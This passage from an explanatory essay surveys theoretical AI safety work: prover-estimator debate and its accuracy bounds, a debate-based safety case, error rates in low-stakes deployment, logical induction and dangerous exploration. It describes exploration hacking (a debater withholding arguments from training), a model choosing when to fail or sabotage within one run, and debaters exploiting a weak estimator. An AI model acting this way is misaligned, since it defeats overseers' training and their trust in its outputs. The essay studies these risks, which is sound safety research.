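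"Approximate" turns out to be strict. Suppose every claim depends on a majority of nine subclaims that split at least six to three, which makes ρ equal to 3, and the debate goes five levels deep. For the theorem to guarantee 95 percent accuracy:

- The prover must be able to answer every subquestion on all but 1 in 72,900 of the main questions, and stability may fail no more often than that.
- Neither debater may be able to gain as much as 1/72,900 by changing its strategy, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1.
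- The estimator may need about 10²⁰ calls to the prover, multiplied by the length of the question and an unspecified constant.

With ten levels, the first two figures become 1 in 17.7 million. If training stops farther from equilibrium, the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy, which could be 99 percent or 40 percent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking success by the prover's average payoff. A high payoff is good evidence only if the estimator plays well, because a dishonest prover can also get a high payoff against a weak estimator. They prove that a good estimator exists, but their construction needs the true answers at every step and, as they say, "cannot be run". In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, UK AISI suspects that an exponential-time construction is unavoidable. As with parity, training may not find a good solution even when one exists.

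The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

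*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The second debater either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random with prescribed probabilities. Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, when in fact most don't. At least a quarter of the studies it counts as supportive are then misreported, so a random pick from them exposes a lie at least one time in four. Over five such levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the lie, and about 4,700 debates catch it with 99 percent certainty. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking every branch would mean examining 9.5 billion subclaims.

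This removes part of the convergence problem, because developers can program the second debater's strategy instead of relying on training to produce it. The first debater must still learn to give correct answers. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgments as a black box can use substantially fewer queries, so handling unstable arguments would require further assumptions.

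### The safety case, claim by claim

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch before the prover-estimator paper appeared. The sketch has four main claims, and proofs can support only parts of the first two.

| Claim | Proposed support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Efficient models that play the equilibrium exist | Proof | Proved under conditions, with the estimator's cost measured relative to the prover's |
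| 1b. Training has settled down | Diminishing returns, plausible outputs | To be tested |
| 1c. It has settled at the global equilibrium | Guarantees of sufficient exploration | Assumed, with no reliable method yet |
| 2a. Debate gives the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proof | Proved under conditions, for stable arguments |
| 2b. Examining every argument would give true answers | Theory, trial debates, tests of judges | To be tested |
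| 2c. Small errors would not change those answers | None yet | Assumed |
| 3. The error rate does not rise during deployment | Continued training | Assumes that training keeps converging |
| 4. The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Analysis of possible attacks | To be tested |

Claim 1c is the weakest. Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can solve small games of this type efficiently when every strategy fits in a table, which a language model's strategies don't. They have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck at a poor local solution. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids some well-rewarded strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

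One proposed test is to keep one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. The test covers only the counterstrategies that the extra training finds, so it doesn't show that the equilibrium is global.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### A hundred errors in a million decisions

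A model can still make mistakes after training reaches an equilibrium. If its error rate is 1 in 10,000, a million decisions contain about 100 errors. If one error in a thousand is catastrophic, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million for a 99 percent chance of no errors in a million decisions. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would require about 300 million test decisions without an error.

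The safety case therefore assumes a low-stakes setting, where causing harm takes many bad actions. The research system works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper. Other models then debate whether the paper is sound, and the company resets the datacentre. Suppose each run involves 10,000 decisions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad. If sabotage takes ten bad decisions in the same run, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 runs is about 1 in 90,000. If five are enough, the chance is about 31 percent.

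But errors may not be independent. UK AISI notes that learning theory usually treats failures as randomly distributed, while the worst case is an AI that chooses when to fail. A model could make all 100 errors in a single run and still have an average error rate of 1 in 10,000. The safety case would need to bound the errors in each run to rule this out.

Training during deployment doesn't remove these errors. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss over T decisions that has the form

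D·k·√T + D·ε·T

up to constants, where D is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between updates, and ε is the error rate at equilibrium. The average loss per decision from the first term goes to zero as T grows. The second term contributes D·ε per decision however long the system runs, which is no comfort if D is a catastrophe.

### Theory and experiments together

UK AISI seeks such guarantees because tests on current models may be too weak as evidence about later ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. In the 2026 interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving expects a "phase shift" once models surpass human intelligence. People can usually tell whether a model's work is good until then, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. The safety case also divides the work, so complexity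 theorists can tackle one of its gaps without first solving the others.

UK AISI also planned experiments on the assumptions. Researchers would make small changes to subclaims to measure stability, build datasets to see whether obfuscated arguments arise, and train models to hack exploration in order to try countermeasures.

In June 2026, members of the team and of the research group Timaeus announced a nonprofit, Resolution, to continue this work. It later received a grant of up to $160 million. Resolution plans to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, and then to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks themselves. It calls debate useless if practical training can't reach debate's equilibria, even if those equilibria are safe.

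In *When Debate Fails*, the first test of the prover-estimator protocol, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a billion-parameter language model to debate questions about long texts. The models ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or making uninformative moves. Guan and Hou argue that the failure wasn't just due to small scale, but their experiment is too small to establish this. They trained for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only in every fifth. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's labels instead of giving it the reward in the theorem. The result shows that training doesn't automatically converge, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem assumes convergence.

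Other evidence is mixed. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the benefit hasn't carried over to other settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Joshua Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system got stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Li and colleagues do mention a debate-like method in large-scale training for mathematics, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

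*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the theory leaves out learning. When an AI system seems to solve NP-hard problems, as the protein-folding program AlphaFold does, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. Complexity classes like PSPACE cover every possible input, so they are of little use for explaining this.

### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a result with much weaker links to practice. They wanted a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Their algorithm, called a logical inductor, sets daily prices for bets that pay one dollar if a statement is true. It satisfies a single condition, which is that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

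Many properties follow from this condition. The prices converge, and in the limit the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. If a fast program lists theorems, the algorithm eventually gives each new theorem a probability near 1 by the time it appears on the list, even if its proof is far too long to check by then. For digits of π that look random to every fast program, the algorithm eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent.

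The guarantee puts no useful bound on how long "eventually" takes. The construction lists all traders and gives the kth a weight of roughly 2^(−k), which limits its profit only to the order of 2^k dollars. If the 100th trader makes ten cents from every mispriced statement, the guarantee allows about 10³¹ such errors. The computing time also grows so fast that nobody could run the algorithm for long. Garrabrant and colleagues presented the algorithm to prove that one computable method can have all these properties, and that proof doesn't require fast convergence. A developer can't use the guarantee to judge whether a system is reliable after a year of training.

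### Agents that must try everything

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied agents for which reaching the limit is itself dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment within some broad class, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current situation. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

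Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per day and has never pressed a certain red button. In one possible world, pressing the button raises the reward to 1 forever, while in another it destroys the agent. To be asymptotically optimal in the first world, the agent must eventually press the button. The two worlds look identical until it does, so it must press the button in the second world too. If the button does nothing the first 1,000 times, the agent still can't give up, because in some other world the higher reward comes on the next press.

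Exploring less and less often doesn't help unless the agent gives up the guarantee. If the agent presses the button on day t with probability 1/t, starting on day 2, the chance that it hasn't pressed the button by day T is 1/T, which goes to zero. If the daily probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 50 percent chance of never pressing the button, and therefore of missing the reward in the good world.

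The definition of optimality doesn't penalize an agent for being destroyed, because every strategy earns nothing afterwards and the agent is therefore doing as well as it can. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which avoids the issue. The power-seeking theorems, by contrast, concern agents that already know their environment and can avoid shutdown without first trying it.

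Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that explores by letting a mentor act for it, and proved only that it approaches the mentor's performance. In debate training, the models explore by making arguments, which limits the harm they can do. A research system that continues to train during deployment also explores through its actions, and Buhl and colleagues rely on an offline datacentre to contain those actions.
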